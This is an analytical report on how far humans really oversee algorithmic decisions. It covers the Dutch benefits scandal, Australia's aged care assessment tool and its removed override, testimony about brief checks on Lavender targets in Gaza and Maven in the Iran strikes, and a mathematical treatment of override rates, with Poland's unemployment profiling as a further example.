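The investigations are largely compatible with this reading and differ mainly in emphasis. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. Its main remedies are limits on algorithms, which would not have changed the repayment rule. The regulator examined the use of nationality and found discrimination both in the model and in the search for organised fraud, where people made the selections. *Ongekend onrecht* found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in running the scheme. The Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening assigned responsibility most broadly, concluding that parliament, government and the courts had all been blind to people and the law in a hardened political climate.

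### Compensation by the end of 2026

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by the end of 2025 the recovery agency had assessed nearly all of them. Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. About 60 per cent got exactly that amount, and the average was about €40,400. The total was just over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

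That may overstate the number of real victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents whom the scandal had not really harmed, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC relied on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the errors delayed help for genuine victims. The ministry did not directly dispute the findings, but said it could not determine the number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

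Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, and many are still waiting. Palmen, whose advice the benefits office had disregarded in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of the recovery. In September 2026 she warned that the government could miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

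The harm to children remains even less settled. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that, despite its promise, the government would not for now reassess the files of all children whom authorities had removed from victims' homes. In a ruling published on 25 November, the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children, who had brought the case. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling.

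### Risk scoring since the scandal

The benefits office dropped the citizenship indicator from its model in October 2018 because, it said, retraining had shown that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. By that reasoning, the office would have kept the indicator if it had still helped. In January 2020 the office's system still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. Staff deleted most of these records over the following months, and the office stopped using the model in 2020. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told parliament that the state secretary for finance endorsed the regulator's conclusions. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

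Removing one model did not deal with the wider practice. The tax administration had also run a system called RAM, which combined large amounts of data about people and businesses, including debts and first and second nationalities. Staff could analyse the data without predefined questions. The payment system has also kept its basic design. According to the Ministerie van Financiën (2025), more than six million households rely on benefits that the state still pays as advances and finalises later, so families can still have to repay money.

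The Netherlands now has a national register of government algorithms, and some cities keep their own, which partly meets Amnesty's call for a public registry. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. They focused on Avola, a tool that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. Through workshops, interviews and surveys with eight city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, they identified dangers that the register did not reveal, including wrongful decisions that people could not contest.

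## Australia's aged care assessments: officials who decide but cannot change the result

In Australia, an algorithm sets the level of ongoing home support for older people assessed for government-funded care. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the official who approves the decision has been able to choose a different level. The assessor talks to the person, often at home, and may have a good idea of how much help they need. The Dutch officials had nearly the reverse problem, because they could change an outcome but did not know why the model had picked the case.

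The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire the health department uses to decide what care older people can get. On that date, the algorithm began setting levels for a new home care programme, Support at Home, under a new Aged Care Act.

### How an assessment becomes a level of support

The department pays outside organisations to carry out assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, an overview from the federal audit office (ANAO). In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment. An assessor visits or phones the person and enters answers about their health, abilities and existing help. The assessor can also use one or more of 11 standard, clinically validated tests of things such as memory or mobility.

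Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the algorithm uses these answers. It works in three layers:

1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the person's needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and unmet needs.

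Two people who cannot shower alone might get different results because one lives with a daughter who helps. The algorithm can assign a person one of eight Support at Home levels, place them in a programme for people with simpler needs, or find them ineligible for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets their priority for Support at Home. According to evidence before the Senate in 2026, the algorithm that assigns the level does not receive assessors' free-text notes, so a detail that fits none of the set answers cannot affect the level.

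The decision then goes to a delegate, an official with the legal power to make it. The delegate approves access to care under section 65 of the Act and decides the level under section 78. But section 78 decisions must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department reads section 81-10 of those rules as not allowing anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level that differs from the algorithm's.

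### What officials can still change

The tool still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason each time they use it. The department's guidance of 31 October 2025 limits what they can use it for.

| What the official wants to do | Does the guidance allow it? |
|---|---|
| Recommend short-term restorative, end-of-life or transition care | Yes |
| Recommend residential care, without ongoing home support as well | Yes |
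| Raise ongoing home support from level 3 to level 4 | No |
| Correct an error in the assessment | Yes, if a delegate requests it within 42 days of the decision |

Officials therefore retain some real choice over the kind of care a person gets, but none over the amount of ongoing home support. If someone's level seems too low, the assessor may be able to recommend a move into residential care but cannot recommend the next level of help at home, even though the programme exists to keep people at home.

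The department planned no exception for First Nations people, and told assessors who asked to consider culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire. It also told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides from the first day as part of managing their contracts, and would help them deal with any that broke the guidance. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted, but an organisation that depends on the department for its income has good reason to discourage overrides.

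The legal rules make this review a rubber stamp. A delegate who reads the file closely and sees that the level is wrong for the person must still approve it, unless someone can trace the error to an answer in the questionnaire. An override rate would not measure the algorithm's accuracy here, because the guidance forbids officials to record a different level when they disagree.

### When the override disappeared

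Sources disagree about when officials lost this power and whether the department had tested the algorithm first, partly because the tool is older than Support at Home. The department ran a three-month trial from April 2023 that produced 22,002 assessments, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data.

At that stage the department had not settled whether a person or the algorithm would make the final decision on funding. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help determine how much responsibility a human decision-maker kept. It based its opinion partly on the possibility that a person would remain responsible, and it did not examine whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace human judgement. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding.

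In October 2025, less than a fortnight before the programme began, staff were still working through example scenarios for the guidance. They had the Robodebt scheme in mind. One email said that independent experts could examine the algorithm, as the Royal Commission had recommended, because it was not a "black box".

The department published the list of permitted overrides on 31 October, in version 8.1 of its assessment manual, and the list took effect the next day. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says released emails show that the department told the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the start that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm. If so, the decision was made shortly before the manual was published.

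The department described the new text as a clarification, but its talking points for calls to assessment organisations said overrides were "now limited" to the listed cases. It also prepared an answer for staff who might object that it was removing their ability to use clinical judgement. An expert analysis in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, said the government had explicitly removed the power, against expert advice. Both descriptions can be accurate. If the new rules never permitted a different level, the manual clarified them, but assessors could still do less on 1 November than they had done before.

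Senate estimates hearings, where senators question officials, revealed that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, according to Aged Care Guide. It also reports that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports a later explanation from the Ombudsman that could reconcile these claims, which is that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had not tested how the final version would work with officials bound to its results.

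### The argument for consistency

The government wants people with similar needs to get similar support. It argues that under the old arrangements, their funding varied with their assessor and region. Someone with a strict assessor has a fair complaint if a neighbour with the same needs gets twice as much help. Overrides could bring these differences back, particularly if some assessors used them often and others rarely. The department also says that money for aged care is limited, so a generous decision for one person may leave less for others.

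The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who independently monitors the system, accepts that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent. But in her submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), she argued that the tool and other features of the programme also ration care and limit government spending. She said that flaws in the tool, along with long waits and high charges, were too often speeding up people's decline and their entry into hospital or residential care. She also found little public evidence explaining how the government had chosen the service classifications. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether a low classification reflects a person's modest needs or the government's budget.

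Assessors object that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), and hundreds of older people have reported being downgraded. The petition describes one such case. The petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour, went from the third of four levels under the old system to the third of eight after reassessment. This brought much less support, and the partner could no longer afford the physiotherapy that helped them keep walking. This is one side's account, but it includes the kind of detail an assessor could have weighed.

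An algorithm assigns the same level to everyone with the same answers, even though their needs may differ. Motor neurone disease, for example, can progress quickly, and an assessor might want to allow for what someone will need in three months. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from a charity for people with the disease, called the system worse than flawed for them.

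Assessors still influence the result when the formula is fixed, because different assessors may enter different answers. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that some organisations were assessing everyone by phone or video to clear their backlogs, and that one assessor had asked an older couple to assess each other's needs during a call. The department replied that most assessments had been face to face since December 2024. Even if that is right, two people with the same needs could get different levels if one was assessed in person and the other by phone.

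Consistency is still a good reason to restrict overrides, but it is a weaker reason to ban them, because the department could require a written explanation for each one, compare override rates between regions and investigate assessors who stood out. The tool already prompts assessors for the explanation. None of the evidence on this tool shows whether assessors' overrides would make the levels more accurate.

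### Do wrong results come from wrong data?

The department has attributed wrong results to data entry errors, which is plausible up to a point. The algorithm follows fixed rules, so a wrong answer can produce the wrong level, and a rushed phone call may well lead to wrong answers. If data entry is the cause, the remedy would be better training and quick corrections.

But correct answers can also produce a wrong level if the formula weights them wrongly. Suppose 100 people get the wrong level, 40 because of a mistaken answer and 60 because of the formula. Officials who noticed all 100 errors could correct only 40. The department's explanation would justify its policy only if mistaken answers caused nearly all the errors, and nobody has published a count.

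The tests themselves add uncertainty, even when the data is entered carefully and the formula is sound. According to the analysis in Aged Care Insite, each of the 11 tools has its own error rate, and these compound. If each test gave a misleading score 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misleading score would be about 14 per cent in an assessment using three tests and about 43 per cent in one using all 11. These figures are only illustrative, and many misleading scores would not change the level, but an assessor who had met the person might notice a score that looked wrong.

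The trial data also had gaps. Taylor Fry found that fewer than 3 per cent of the 22,002 participants had completed the scales for incontinence or for depression in older people, probably because few met the criteria for those tests. Very few completed the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors to use them. One of these tests was designed for Indigenous people, and the department later offered this kind of culturally appropriate tool in place of an override. Later assessments may have filled these gaps.

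An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a level. Evidence to the Senate in 2026 recorded 24 changed outcomes among 181 finished internal reviews, or 13 per cent. Aged Care Guide instead reports 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 with no legal standing, which means reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of review, so neither gives a dependable error rate.

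Using either count to test the department's explanation has a further problem. If the rules bind reviewers as they bind delegates, a reviewer can raise someone's level only by changing the answers in the assessment. Every successful review would then look like a case of bad data, whatever the actual cause. If a person's answers were all correct but their level was too low, the decision would be counted as affirmed.

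The department's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its case for consistency. If most wrong levels come from what assessors enter, a person's support still depends on who assessed them. An assessor who cannot change the level may also be tempted to change the answers until the level looks right. That would be harder to detect than an open override and would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

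Outside experts could help separate the two kinds of error by running the same answers through the formula themselves, but they could not do so from the law alone. The email that described the tool as no black box also noted that the rules set out only the first two layers. The rules omitted the regression equations, the statistical formulas that the third layer uses to weigh compounding factors. A delegate trying to check a level by hand would have faced the same obstacle.

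### Attempts to restore human judgement

By February 2026 the complaints had reached parliament, where the independent member Monique Ryan asked Rae whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, also compared the system to Robodebt. Both schemes used a formula that staff could not correct, but Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, while the department interprets aged care law as preventing officials from departing from the result.

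In April the Ombudsman began an investigation. Critics objected that it would cover complaints about the tool but not the tool itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

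Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) reported that the bill would let assessors vary a result they judged inaccurate on clinical grounds, require notices to explain how the tool had been used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the power as one to overturn results that understate a person's needs or priority. Overrides used only to correct such results would raise costs, which may partly explain the government's resistance. The same article reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These examples warrant investigation, but they cannot establish how often the tool is wrong.

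The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill together, and the Senate passed it with their support on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). It did not become law, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it in the House of Representatives.

In mid-2026 the department added an editing function to the tool. This may make it easier to fix a wrong answer, but it did not give officials the power to change the level. In the report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate.

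The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The proposed audit body was a matter for the whole government, but the department had more direct control over plain explanations and public access to the algorithm. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, almost a year after its staff had discussed opening the algorithm to experts. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce results. Without more transparency, the Ombudsman wrote, the tool was a "technological black box". Staff had said the tool was not a black box, but they meant its internal workings rather than what the public could see, which was the Ombudsman's concern.

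The investigation did not test how accurate the algorithm's clinical results were, so critics had reason to want a direct examination in April. The findings are strong evidence that officials lack power and the public lacks information, but they do not establish how many people have too little care.

The Ombudsman recommended a law to let delegates substitute a different decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and referred to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. In November a Senate committee called in an interim report for immediate legislation to let human assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) describes this as a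 power for clinicians.

It matters who can override the algorithm. The assessor has spoken to the person, while the delegate has the legal authority but may know only what is in the file. Giving the power to delegates alone would work only if assessors could tell them plainly that a level was wrong, and why. If only assessors had it, delegates would be approving the assessor's judgement instead of the algorithm's.

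The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. If the department's reading of the rules is right, the law would have to change before an official on the new route could approve a higher level based on the same answers.

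## Military targeting: testimony about checks lasting seconds

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers said that early in the war in Gaza, they and their colleagues had approved people whom software had proposed as bombing targets. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military says its rules require an analyst to examine every target independently. The officers spoke anonymously about secret work, unlike the Australian officials whom the Royal Commission could compel to explain Robodebt, so readers have to weigh their accounts against the military's.

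Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, reported the testimony for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian, which published a parallel report. Both reports rely on the same witnesses, so the Guardian's does not independently confirm the original.

### What the officers said Lavender did

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a machine-learning program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone whose rating reached the army's threshold became a potential target, and the number of names rose and fell as the army moved it. B., the most senior of the six sources, said the program marked 37,000 people at its peak.

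The army needed so many names because it had changed its policy. In earlier wars it bombed people in their homes, with civilians present, only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to gather evidence of the person's role, which was slow but manageable for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army allowed such strikes on every member of the armed wings, whatever their rank. Its staff could not gather evidence in the same way on tens of thousands of people.

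The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had chosen a name or looking at the underlying intelligence. The people Lavender wrongly marked included militants' relatives, police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

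The true error rate may have been higher than 10 per cent. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training examples. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. The error rate in the sample may not hold for names that the program added after the army lowered the threshold.

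### Which step took 20 seconds

The officers described a sequence of steps for suspected junior militants:

1. Lavender marked a person as a suspected militant.
2. An officer confirmed that the person was a man. This was the check that took B. about 20 seconds.
3. Other software linked the man to a house and alerted an officer when he appeared to be at home.
4. The army estimated how many civilians a strike would kill and compared the figure with a limit.
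5. If the estimate was within the limit, the strike could go ahead.

The 20 seconds were therefore only the part of the decision to bomb spent confirming who the target was. But nobody checked again in the later steps whether the man was a militant, so if Lavender had confused him with somebody else, the mistake would go through to the strike.

The check relied on the armed wings having no women, so a female target had to be an error. It could not detect when a man had been wrongly identified as a target. Yet B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. B. did dozens of these checks a day and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

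Some simple arithmetic shows the scale:

$$37{,}000 \times 20\ \text{seconds} = 740{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 206\ \text{hours}$$

$$37{,}000 \times 10\% = 3{,}700\ \text{wrong names}$$

Five officers working eight-hour shifts could finish 206 hours of checks in just over five days. At half an hour per name, they would need 18,500 hours, or well over a year. If one in five of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to a woman, the check would stop 740 and pass the other 2,960. These figures are illustrative. The 37,000 were potential targets at the peak, not people the army killed, and the number of mistaken strikes could be far from 3,700.

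*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) also reports problems with later steps, such as estimating how many people were in a house. In previous wars, staff spent a long time establishing this number. In this one, software took the number of prewar residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. If half had fled, a house with ten residents counted as holding five people. If one such house was empty and another still held all ten, the estimate would be correct on average but wrong for both houses. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

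Two officers said the limit in the first weeks was 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant targeted. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. To kill some senior commanders, the army authorised strikes it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

Hours could also pass between the alert and the bombing. One officer described a target who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force struck at three in the morning, he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families were in the building. Officers only sometimes confirmed the location again before a strike.

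After a strike, the army used to check routinely whom it had killed, but the officers said it stopped doing this for low-ranking targets to save time. Without these checks, it would have had no regular way to discover wrong approvals or learn whether Lavender was getting better or worse. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, found no indication that the military corrected the model while using it.

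Some of the officers defended the short check. One argued that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time, and that an army at war has to accept some mistakes about junior militants. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right that a grieving soldier would choose targets badly, but an analyst could have used the program's list and then looked for evidence that each name was a mistake. The investigation gives no error rate for the older process, so it cannot show how many mistakes such an analyst would have caught.

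### The military's reply

The Israeli military told +972 that its AI tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify each target. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack.

A longer statement, IDF (2024), which the military last updated on 19 October 2026, describes three human decisions. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff may not treat a person's presence in Lavender as sufficient grounds. They must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm strike by strike, and may not approve strikes by category.

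Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that the two accounts are largely compatible. In his view, the military describes how its tools and procedure are meant to work, while the officers describe what people did under pressure. He also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks.

This explains much of the disagreement about what Lavender is. A database can hold ratings that one analyst treats as a starting point and another treats as an answer. +972 also obtained slides from a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The colonel said that the military set a threshold for attack, but that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' description of how such a system works, but doesn't show how long anyone spent checking its results.

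The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the army permitted. The military says that independent examination is compulsory. The officers say that the army gave general approval to skip it, which would mean that they were following instructions. Both could be true if some units adopted a practice that the written rules prohibited. In The New Yorker's *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), Abraham said that the male-or-female check was the protocol "in certain areas" of the military. He added that some junior officers found it so outrageous that they checked more than they had to.

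Elliott also uses the pace of the bombing as evidence. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review them at any one time, and doubts they could have done so properly. His figures would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried for a decision to bomb but 50 times as long as B.'s check. The strikes also came before the army's reported approval of Lavender's lists, so they cannot confirm what happened afterwards.

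In a comment on the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected that a lawyer does not have to review every target. He thought the same facts could describe an army using technology to comply with the law and reduce civilian harm. He also criticised Elliott for relying on unnamed sources.

### What the testimony can establish

The claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
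|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | Denies that it has such a kill list |
| About 10 per cent were wrong | Several officers, citing an internal check | Says its tools reduce errors |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | Several officers | Says analysts must examine each target independently |
| The check took about 20 seconds | One officer, B. | Same reply |
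| The limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant | Two officers | Says it assesses each strike individually |

The best-known figure therefore comes from one man describing his own work. He is more credible because he had direct knowledge of it and admitted something that reflected badly on him. Several colleagues gave the same account of what the check involved. Their combined testimony is good evidence that at least some officers approved targets this way.

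The six sources' accounts don't show how common these brief checks were. All six had volunteered to speak to a reporter they knew to be critical of the military, and most were critical of what it had asked them to do. Officers who examined each target carefully would have had less reason to come forward. The sources also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, but others said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. They may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently.

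Israel's military censor vetted the article, as the law requires for reporting on intelligence. The censor looks for secrets rather than errors, so its review does not show that the military accepted the article's claims. Readers also cannot tell what the censor removed. Logs of how long officers kept each file open and how many names they rejected would be much stronger evidence than another interview.

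### What the law asks of the person who approves

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must also refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

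"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law sets no minimum number of seconds for a check. A soldier under fire can check less than an officer planning to bomb a house that night. The officers who spoke to +972 described targets who were at home with their families, not fighting at the time. If some of their colleagues managed to check more than the protocol required, more checking was feasible, at least for them. The military could answer that it had too few analysts to do this for every name, but it had chosen to pursue that many people.

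The duty also applies to each attack. An officer who knows that nine in ten of a program's names are correct still does not know whether a particular name is. Using a program as one source of evidence can be lawful, and an officer might reasonably need less other evidence if the program is very accurate. But a check that cannot reveal whether a man is a civilian does little to verify that he is not. Under civilian laws on automated decisions, it matters whether a person really influenced the outcome, whereas this duty would apply equally to a list that a clerk had written by hand.

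The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise their use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. It is also unclear how far the directive covers a separate intelligence program that recommends targets to people.

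### The human role in US strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir that draws on satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

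Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His remarks covered who makes the decision, but not how long that person has or what they look at. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officers supposedly reviewed every target, and that observers feared they would rely too much on the system. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done its job and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

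The number of strikes is not a measure of how carefully people reviewed them, because many people can work at once and may have studied some targets long before a war. The attack on a primary school in Minab is more specific evidence. On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was at fault for the school strike and may have used outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old targeting data against imagery or other data, according to The New York Times (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who compiled the target lists.

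Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of the story in a partisan newsletter, says the review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings, so AI's exact role remained unresolved.

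These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have left an old record uncorrected, Maven could have recommended the site based on that record, and an officer could have approved it without looking for anything newer. Petraeus may well be right that a person made the final decision, but that person could still have failed to check the record. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, whoever or whatever proposed the target.

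Officers in the Gaza testimony who confirmed only that a target was male could not have discovered that he was a civilian. At Minab, a reviewer with enough time could have caught the error, because the military had a procedure for updating old data and a note that the site was a school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. Reviewers would then know what to check, but they would still need time to check it. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

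The Israeli military says its tools reduce the risk of errors, and Cooper credited precision as well as speed for the results in Iran. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tested this kind of claim against early US experiments with military AI in Somalia. He found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, though more frequent strikes or looser rules could also have caused the increase.

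## Administrative records: how often officials overrule the system

The Gaza testimony could not show how common brief checks were. When staff accept or reject a system's outputs on screen, their agency can calculate the override rate, which is the share of outputs that officials change. A low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong, because reviewers of an accurate system rarely need to change anything.

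### What a low override rate can establish

Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of right outputs that officials wrongly change. Suppose that officials who catch an error always replace it with the right answer. Some overrides then correct errors, and the rest create them:

$$\text{override rate} = ec + (1-e)f$$

The decisions that are still wrong after review are the errors officials missed plus the ones they introduced:

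$$\text{remaining error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Here are three imaginary offices that each review 10,000 outputs.

| | Poor system, poor review | Good system, good review | Good system, harmful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate ($e$) | 10% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Catch rate ($c$) | 5% | 100% | 20% |
| Right outputs wrongly changed ($f$) | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Errors corrected | 50 of 1,000 | 60 of 60 | 40 of 200 |
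| Errors introduced | 9 | 0 | 980 |
| Total overrides | 59 | 60 | 1,020 |
| Wrong decisions left | 959 | 0 | 1,140 |

The offices with poor review and good review both override about 0.6 per cent of the system's decisions, but the one with poor review still gets 9.6 per cent of its decisions wrong, while the one with good review gets none wrong. The office with harmful review has by far the highest override rate, and its staff would have made fewer mistakes by approving all of the system's decisions.

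A low rate does establish one thing. Subtracting the system's error rate from the remaining error gives the net effect of review on accuracy:

$$\text{remaining error} - e = (1-e)f - ec$$

The two terms on the right add up to the override rate, so the difference between them cannot exceed that rate. If officials change 0.6 per cent of outputs, the error rate after review is within 0.6 percentage points of the system's own, so review has hardly affected overall accuracy, however careful it was. An agency in this position depends on its software being accurate and should have evidence that it is.

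The override rate also puts a ceiling on the catch rate, because officials cannot have corrected more errors than they made changes:

$$c \le \frac{\text{override rate}}{e}$$

When officials override 0.6 per cent of a system's decisions and the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they catch at most 6 per cent of its errors. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they might catch up to 60 per cent. A credible estimate of the system's error rate could therefore reveal poor review even if nobody had observed the reviewers.

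### Poland: disagreement that leaves no trace

To estimate an error rate, people have to agree on what counts as an error. That was difficult with the system that sorted Poland's unemployed from 2014 to 2019. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software added up points for the answers to 24 questions worth up to 8 points each. A total above 22 put a job seeker in the second category, and a total above 59 in the third. Women automatically received one extra point, so a man whose answers came to 59 points would go into the second category, while a woman who gave the same answers would go into the third with 60.

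Both results are correct under the ministry's formula, so an auditor who checked only the addition would miss the mistake, which is that people in the same position were treated differently.

People in the second category could apply for the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could not get the regular forms of support, and GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) reports that 38 per cent of local offices ran no programme for them. Some job seekers may still have preferred the third category for its one advantage, free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

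Staff could change a category only in exceptional circumstances, according to GISWatch. An override rate from these offices would partly measure how strictly managers interpreted that condition, and it would miss officials who disagreed less visibly. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to what the job seeker expected.

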